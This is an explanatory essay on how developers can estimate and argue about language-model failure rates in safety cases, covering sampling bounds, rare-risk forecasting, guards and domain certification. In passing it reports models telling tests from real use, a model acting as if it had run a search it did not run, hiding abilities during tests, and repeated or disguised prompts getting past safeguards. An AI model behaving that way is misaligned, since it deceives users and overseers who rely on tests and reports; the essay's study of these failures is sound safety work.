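We can estimate p from a random sample without writing down P(x) for every prompt, which nobody could do. A random sample of last month's logs contains each kind of prompt about as often as users sent it, so the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of p for that month. This holds even for features nobody thought to define as attributes, such as typos, odd topics and attached letters. The calculation doesn't require any of the five conditions that make a driving grid useful.

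Random sampling is a poor way to find faults, though. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. Testers who want to find faults should look for difficult prompts, but they can't calculate a failure rate from the number of faults they find.

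### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n prompts independently and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If prompts fail at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in a random sample of n falls to 5 per cent when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than about 3/n. Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

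The table applies the rule to an illustrative service that answers a billion prompts a day.

| Prompts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

A million prompts without a failure are thus compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the sample cannot show that. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, the developer would need three full days of traffic without a failure.

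Carmakers have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. By the rule of three, that excluded only rates above about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

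Prompts are much easier to collect than miles of driving, though a prompt is not equivalent to a mile. The illustrative service receives 275 million prompts in under seven hours, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Judging the answers is harder than judging driving, because a wrong drug dose may not be as obvious as a fatal crash.

### Sampling before release

A new model has no logs before people use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's workaround. OpenAI picks user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful text or deceiving the user about tool use.

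They tried this on several GPT-5-series releases. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

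Models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use and may behave differently in them, which is another advantage of real prompts. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of traditional test runs as tests, but gave that label to only 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

A sample of prompts supports claims only about the set of conversations it came from. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the coding product and any conversation with an attached file. A low failure rate in their data is therefore weak evidence that failures are also rare when a user attaches a 40-page contract.

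They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit to detect it. They assumed that the audit detects any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 items, and they wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. This gave a threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000. A misbehaviour just below that rate could occur more than 28,000 times a day at the illustrative service.

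### How much has the sample missed?

A clean sample bounds the failure rate, but testers may also want to know how often users will ask for something that the sample did not include at all. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this during their work on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calls the quantity they estimated the missing mass, meaning the total probability of all types absent from the sample. The estimate is

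missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in n prompts.

Suppose that, in a sample of 10,000 prompts, 1,200 are each the only one of its type. If testers set aside one prompt, its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of those 1,200. So 12 per cent of the sampled prompts are of a type not found in the rest of the sample, and about 12 per cent of future prompts should likewise be of new types.

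The estimate is accurate for samples of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of prompts sampled. For 10,000 prompts, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. The same 10,000 prompts could give any of these results (the counts are invented):

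| What counts as a type | Types that occur once | Estimated share of future prompts of new types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 0.03% |
| Detailed description of the request | 1,200 | 12% |
| Exact wording | 9,500 | 95% |

All three estimates can be correct, so a developer can report only the top row and say that the sample has missed almost nothing, while a critic can use the bottom row to say that it has missed almost everything. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to units of prompts and also concludes that whether new units stop appearing depends on how finely the analyst separates them, not on the task. If the software counts paraphrases as separate units, more units occur only once and the estimate rises. Clustering can make the estimate too low, because a method that discards small clusters also discards the rare types on which the estimate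 depends.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by applying the estimate only to failures, because *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* shows how to restrict it to items of interest. If six kinds of failure each occur exactly once in a million prompts, about six in every million future prompts should produce a new kind of failure. Testers still have to decide which failures are of the same kind, but they have far fewer failures to sort than prompts.

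### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Under the rule of three, every success counts the same, even though the model comes closer to failing on some prompts than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular harmful behaviour. A prompt may get a refusal every time testers try it and still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

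They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the sample. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for the riskiest prompts

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer prompts. In the example below, the first two rows are invented measurements and the rest are calculated from the line.

| Size of the group | Elicitation probability that one prompt in the group should reach |
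|---|---|
| 100 prompts (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 prompts (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 prompts (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 prompts (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by two-thirds, where p is the probability that the worst prompt in the set elicits a harmful answer. From a sample of 1,000 prompts with no harmful answers, a developer can therefore infer that a set of 100,000 probably contains one that elicits harm fairly often.

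Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller test with whole answers, their predictions of when the highest risk would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of the time.

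A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to delay a release, but too coarse for stating a failure rate. The forecast rests on ten scores, so a different sample can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues also drew the sample and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Such errors can occur when the sample lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the other prompts. Fitting the line better won't help if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones.

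Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. In a game where a small model has to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

Other work makes the elicitation probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer x by

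(probability of x from the original model) / (probability of x from the altered model).

Angell and colleagues' method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. The chance that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would help with a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent in the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

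They then accurately predicted the highest risk among the rest of their prompts from a sample of 30 per cent. But this was easier than forecasting real use, because all the prompts were rewordings of the same 309 requests.

### What breaks the inference

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) points out that the mileage argument assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. Neither assumption holds for long with a language model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although updates to the standing instructions may explain some of this. Older data were still informative, but when they replaced recent conversations with WildChat prompts from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their predictions rose from a factor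 of 1.75 to 2.44.

New tools cause a bigger problem, because old conversations contain no requests that depend on them and no results from them. Even existing tools are hard to simulate. The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real service. In a later experiment with coding agents, they gave the simulator resources including a copy of the original code and past tool results. A model then did little better than chance at telling simulated work from real work.

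The old claim also no longer applies after an update to the model, because the clean results came from the previous version. The developer can rerun the same prompts, but needs a fresh sample if engineers have used those prompts to fix the model.

The people or models that judge the answers can miss failures. If a grader catches a share s of them, a clean sample bounds only the failures the grader would have caught, so the bound on all failures becomes 3/(sn). A grader that catches half doubles the illustrative service's bound from 3,000 failures a day to 6,000. If the grader never recognises a particular failure, such as a wrong dose that it also takes to be right, no number of prompts can bound that failure. Graders can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1 good answer in 10,000 will flag about 100 in a million, and someone has to check those before calling the sample clean.

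Prompts from one conversation are not independent, because a misunderstanding at the start can cause errors in every later answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limits its statistical method to tasks that each begin in a new chat, and says that agents and long conversations need a different approach.

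The inference is least reliable when people search for failures on purpose. An attacker does not choose prompts at random, and can reuse or publish any that work. Repeating a prompt that rarely works can also succeed. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer each time it is sent, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, which gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them on a single attempt. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

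Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, can uncover such failures but cannot say how common they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define an artificial distribution of prompts so that they can get a probability from a directed search. Their software moves toward worse behaviour in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities, so three stages of 1 in 10 give 1 in 1,000. The results changed substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The figures are still useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

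### Reweighting with attributes

Attributes become useful again when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose testers sort prompts into "medicines" and "everything else" and draw 10,000 at random from each group. The model fails on 100 of the medicines prompts (1 per cent) and 10 of the others (0.1 per cent). The raw failure rate is 110 in 20,000, or 0.55 per cent, but medicines prompts make up only 5 per cent of real use. The testers therefore have to weight each group's failure rate pᵢ by its share of use wᵢ:

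p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.145%.

If medicines prompts later rise to 20% of use, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%. The failure rate has nearly doubled with the same model, and the developer can calculate this without running another test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, including Khastgir, who wrote the British driving taxonomy, use weights of this kind at two levels. A coding domain might contain Python and C++, each with its own share of use.

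By the same arithmetic, testers can sample risky prompts more heavily, as long as they correct for this afterward. Williams and colleagues suggest doing so for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a related method, in which software learns which inputs are likely to cause failures and samples more of them. It found that models with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy still differed in failure rate by up to a factor of 2.4.

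Reweighting requires much less of a list of attributes than a coverage claim does. It works even if the model behaves differently on prompts in the same group, as long as the mix of prompts within each group stays the same. But if the service becomes popular with new parents, more of the medicines prompts will be about infants, and the 1 per cent figure may no longer hold.

Small groups also have weak bounds. If a million prompts produce no failures and 1,000 of them are about medicines, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million for all users but 3 in 1,000 for questions about medicines. The second figure applies to a pharmacy whose customers ask only about medicines. If the developer adds a tool that can order prescriptions, the old sample gives no failure rate for requests that use it, so reweighting can't cover those requests until someone tests them.

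## How can a safety case use an incomplete description of its inputs?

Neither a list of attributes nor a sample of past prompts can cover everything people will ask a language model, so a developer who waited for a complete description would never finish a safety case. The argument has to rest partly on something other than the prompts, such as what the model is able to do or which answers it can give.

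### Safety in a setting and safety of a model

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" safety. Downstream safety, the older tradition, starts with a product in a particular setting. Engineers list the hazards, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, trace each one to possible faults, and add controls. Upstream safety, which is what AI companies mostly practise, starts with the model. Developers test what it can do, ask red teams to attack it, then retrain it or add filters. Very little of this depends on who will use the model or for what.

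Upstream work does not need to describe uses, but its results are hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues point out that attackers get past some models' safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts, whereas safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. How much this difference matters depends on what a successful attack leads to in a given setting, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

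Downstream engineers sometimes analyse a component before they know where it will go, and a car safety standard allows this. One of the three had advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing every arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car, but a motor has only a handful of arrangements. A general-purpose language model has more uses than anyone can list, which is why Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each application.

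To join the two approaches, McDermid and colleagues suggest that model developers describe the general ways models go wrong, and that product engineers then work out what each would mean in their own setting. Process engineers already do something similar in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). For each flow in a plant, they ask what would happen if it were missing, present when it should not be, too large, or of the wrong substance. For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, "too large" might be an adult dose for a 7-kilo baby, and "missing" might be leaving out a warning about alcohol.

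This method needs a list of ways an answer can be wrong instead of a list of prompts. A short list could cover many cases, but it too could have gaps. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and leave the details to future research.

### A structure for both arguments

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a structure that can cover both kinds of safety. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the argument has four linked parts. The top part is about ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The second is about the whole system in its setting. Below that, two parts address the AI model itself, one for models trained for a single purpose and the other for general-purpose models. A product built on a general-purpose model can use both of these model parts.

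The system part is useful to anyone with an incomplete description because it contains the claims that the system is safe enough inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe enough outside it. To support the second claim, the developer has to explain what the system does when the description doesn't cover its situation, such as handing over to a person.

A situation can also match the written description but differ in a way the description omits. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Under standard procedure, a nurse should have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give a verbal instruction and write the prescription afterward. A developer who relied on the written procedure might build a system that blocks the drug until a prescription appears, even though the patient would be within the declared context throughout.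 Habli and colleagues therefore recommend studying how staff actually work before automating any of their tasks.

The developer of a general-purpose model argues about one capability at a time, showing either that the model cannot use it to cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues conclude that some behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests, are worrying in any context, so developers should establish with high confidence that the model does not show them. They would assess the remaining risks as soon as someone decides where the model will be used. That is sensible for a hospital product, but the context for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use may never become much more specific than use by anyone for any purpose.

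### Arguing from what a model cannot do

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for such a chatbot based on an inability argument. The objective is for the system to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer identifies the capabilities a model would need to cause serious harm, sets a limit for each, and presents test results to show that the model stays below those limits. If the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, nobody would need to list the prompts that might lead to one.

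The argument still assumes that the testers' prompts brought out the model's full ability. A user who finds a better prompt, or connects the model to better tools, may get more out of it than the testers did. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to their sketch. The margin covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, and they require a new safety case once progress has used it up. They also assume that people reach the model only through the developer's service, where another AI system monitors activity and flags suspected violations for staff.

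Inability arguments work much better for some harms than for others. A model that knows too little chemistry to help a poisoner may also know too little to recommend a safe dose of paracetamol, so a lack of ability can contribute to ordinary mistakes. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that risks from malfunction are less closely tied to dangerous capabilities and that how to address them is still an open question.

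They also expect inability arguments to become less useful as models grow more capable and cross the limits. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards prevent harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe (deference). The inputs matter again in all three arguments. A control argument, for instance, requires safeguards that work on the prompts people will actually send, including prompts from determined attackers. McDermid and colleagues are especially doubtful about deference, because an adviser trained on similar data may share the model's weaknesses.

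Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since written fuller sketches, including an inability argument for cyberattacks and a control argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise this line of work from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They found that one sketch offers evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

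Their main complaint is that, in these cases, a model is considered safe because its developer looked for problems before release and found none. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. A safety case that depends mostly on final tests is only as good as the choice of test prompts, but evidence about training can help with prompts that nobody tried. For example, if a developer removed detailed weapons information from the training data, that is some evidence of safety however a user words the request, although the developer would still have to check that the model hadn't learned the information in some other way.

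### Small domains for guards

A safety case can also leave the model unexplained and argue about the components that check its output. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) do not think anyone can currently understand a learned component well enough to vouch for it. They propose surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can vouch for. A guard for a car might apply the brakes when radar detects an obstacle, whatever the learned software has decided.

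One guard for all conditions would intervene too often or too crudely, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for a small domain, or "micro-ODD". In traffic, the guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras to look further ahead and control the speed. A detector recognises the current domain and selects the guard. Engineers must also be able to justify trusting the detector, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

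They work this out for vehicles. In a language application, a guard could have a domain small enough to parameterize even if the domain of prompts is too large. Suppose a guard on the medicines assistant reads the drug, the dose and the patient's weight from each draft answer, and allows at most 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram. A dose of 1,000 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult is about 14 milligrams per kilogram, so it passes. The same dose for a 7-kilogram baby is about 143 milligrams per kilogram, so it fails. If the weight is missing, the assistant has to ask for it. Each of these attributes has a unit or comes from a fixed list, and the guard always gives the same result for the same values.

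The weak point is the detector, which must detect a dose in an answer in any language, even if the answer says "two spoonfuls". If it misses the dose, the guard never runs. Payments are easier to guard because the model must use a tool to pay, and the software receives the amount as a separate field. But if the model has misread "1.500 euros" as one and a half, the guard checks a payment of €1.50, which is well below any limit, and allows it.

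Bloomfield and Rushby are much less optimistic about guards for general-purpose models, because the hazards depend on how the model is used and a guard often can't identify the use. For instance, a request to rewrite a text could come from a non-native speaker or a plagiarist, and the guard may be unable to distinguish them. A narrower product eliminates some hazards. A medical adviser never needs instructions for making chemical weapons, so its designers can prevent it from requesting them from the underlying model.

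### Can a model tell that it has left its domain?

An agent that acts in the physical world can check its surroundings as well as its instructions. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot told to visit three rooms before 15:00. One layer of software checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules. A second checks whether the robot is certified for the building's current state, and a third controls its movements. If one room is closed for a clinical procedure, the second layer blocks that visit. In a dim corridor, it lets the robot continue at a limited speed.

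The second layer's ODD describes the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the time and occupancy, who has authority, and social limits such as privacy. None of these is an attribute of text. Outside this domain, the guarantees of the later layers no longer apply. Inside it, the developer can combine the three layers' success probabilities. Without assuming that failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is at least

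p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

which is 97 per cent if each is 99 per cent. The first layer still has to interpret the words of the request, though, and Bensalem and colleagues list the translation of informal intentions into checkable rules as an open problem.

With a chatbot, the words may be the only thing to check. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to a domain that a developer has described in the models' standing instructions. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. Each set gave the assistant's role, what it should and should not do, a standard reply for other requests, and some examples.

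In each language, every assistant received three kinds of question:

- 50 questions within its domain, which three people had checked
- 3,351 plainly off-topic questions from a multiple-choice exam benchmark
- the same 3,351 questions after another model had rewritten them to look as if they belonged in the domain

Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English. The table shows English error rates for some of the larger models and one small model.

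| Model | Valid questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

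All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to current models. The best two show that a model can keep to a described domain quite well. But both error rates have to be low at once, because a model can avoid off-topic answers by refusing often, as GPT-4o mini did.

The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because exam questions have little to do with a bank's business. Questions near the boundary between on-topic and off-topic would be harder, even for people. The scoring may also be too strict, because it counts a rewritten question as off-topic whatever the new context. For example, if an employee says that a physics question is part of a training course, a human resources assistant might reasonably help with it.

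Other results suggest that the models did not apply a consistent boundary to the domain. Qwen-3 answered 71.3 per cent of the disguised questions in English but 38.4 per cent in Hindi. Letting a model reason before it answered had mixed effects, although Lei and colleagues conclude that it makes a model easier to fool. With reasoning, refusals of the disguised English questions fell from 17.5 to 3.9 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 but rose from 24.0 to 93.1 per cent for the 30-billion version.

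One off-topic answer could also lead to more. As a human resources helper, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6 per cent of plain off-topic questions and 68.9 per cent of disguised ones. Immediately after it answered a disguised question, those rates fell to 53.0 and 2.8 per cent. Leaving the domain made the model worse at detecting that it had left, whereas a car that strays onto a closed road can still read its rain sensor.

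Lei and colleagues tried two simple fixes, each a sentence added after the user's question. The first is an instruction to set aside the preceding text and focus on the model's standing instructions. With it, Llama-3.3 answered 14.6 per cent of the disguised questions, down from 95.8 per cent, and refused only 1.7 per cent of the valid ones. The second is an instruction to reduce the question to its simplest form before answering. With it, GPT-5 answered 25.5 per cent of the disguised questions, down from 36.7 per cent.

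For some other models, the reminder mostly produced more refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on valid questions rose from 3.3 to 43.4 per cent, and Mistral's in Hindi rose from 33.4 to 81.4 per cent. A developer would have to test any such fix on its own model and in every language it supports. Even a model with the best scores may fail against a new disguise. Lei and colleagues used a further transformation to get a coding answer out of assistants built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and they call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

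### Limiting the answers instead of the questions

A developer can avoid describing prompts altogether by limiting what comes out. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, define a set F of forbidden answers, meaning coherent text outside the intended domain. A system has a domain certificate at level ε if, for every possible prompt x and every answer y in F,

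P(y | x) ≤ ε.

A claim about "every possible prompt" covers prompts from attackers and prompts in styles nobody has thought of, so it needs no operational profile or list of prompt attributes.

To obtain such a bound, Emde and colleagues use two models. The main model, L, is a capable one that writes the answers. The guide, G, is a small model that has learned only from text within the domain, and it never sees the user's prompt. When L proposes an answer, the system compares how probable the two models find it. For an answer of N tokens (words or parts of words), it accepts the answer only if

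L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where the developer chooses k. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

The bound follows almost directly from this rule. On one try, the chance of returning a particular answer is either zero, if the rule rejects it, or L(y | x), which the rule has just limited. With T tries, the chance is at most T times as large, so

P(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

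The user's prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. An attacker may be able to make L very likely to write a tax-fraud plan, but G never receives the attacker's prompt and still assigns such a plan a low probability.

Suppose k is 3, T is 1 and an answer has ten tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻²⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻¹¹. If it gives each token of a valid answer a probability of 0.2, the formula yields about 110. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound does not restrict that answer. Short answers are harder to rule out. If the off-topic answer has only two tokens, the bound is 0.0064.

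Emde and colleagues tried the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For medicine, they combined Llama-3-8B with a guide model about one-fortieth of its size. Used as a simple detector at its best setting, the comparison between the two models rejected 99 per cent of off-topic answers and only 1 per cent of valid ones. A certificate requires rejecting more valid answers, because it has to hold for the hardest off-topic answer in the test set. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the system refused 15 per cent of valid answers.

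| Certificate | Score on a medical benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| ε = 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The bound in these certificates applies to each forbidden answer separately, not to all of them together. Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for an example service that receives 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. At about 315 million requests a year, that bound would allow each forbidden answer about once every three years. With 10,000 forbidden answers, it would allow about 3,000 off-topic answers a year in total. The true number might be far lower, but the certificate does not guarantee that.

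Nobody can list every forbidden answer either, so Emde and colleagues check the bound on a finite set of off-topic texts. For medicine, they took these texts from a collection of general-knowledge questions. The developer therefore has to collect off-topic answers instead of describing prompts. The guide's training data also serve as a description of the domain, but a reader of the safety case could not easily check it.

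The guide also evaluates an answer without its question. For a tax assistant, "Once a year" might be the correct answer to how often a tax report is due, but the system might also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. A small guide also cannot reliably distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues say that their method can keep a model from discussing other subjects but probably cannot align it. The method would also do little for a general-purpose model, because a guide trained on every subject would rate almost any fluent answer as plausible, and few answers would have a useful bound.

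### One claim, written three ways

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to make a safety claim about its medicines assistant. Its description of prompts covers 40 medicines, 5 languages and 4 kinds of question, which makes 800 cells. The figures below are invented, and the second claim uses the rule of three.

| Basis | Claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | The assistant answered at least one test prompt safely in each of the 800 cells. | It behaves similarly on the other prompts in each cell. |
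| Sampled failure rate | It gave no dangerous answers to 30,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's use, so with 95 per cent confidence it does so for at most 1 prompt in 10,000. | Future prompts come from the same mix, and the graders recognise dangerous answers. |
| Bounded output | Whatever anyone types, the chance of any particular answer on a list of 5,000 off-topic answers is at most 1 in 100,000. | The answers on the list are a fair stand-in for the off-topic answers that matter. |

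In the BIG structure, the first two claims would support the argument that the assistant is safe inside its operating context, and the third would support the argument about what happens outside it.

Suppose a parent asks about paracetamol for a 7-kilo baby, and the assistant recommends an adult dose. The first claim may still be true, if the test prompt in that cell was about an adult. The second can also be true, as long as such errors stay rare. The third doesn't cover the error, because a wrong dose is still an answer about medicines.
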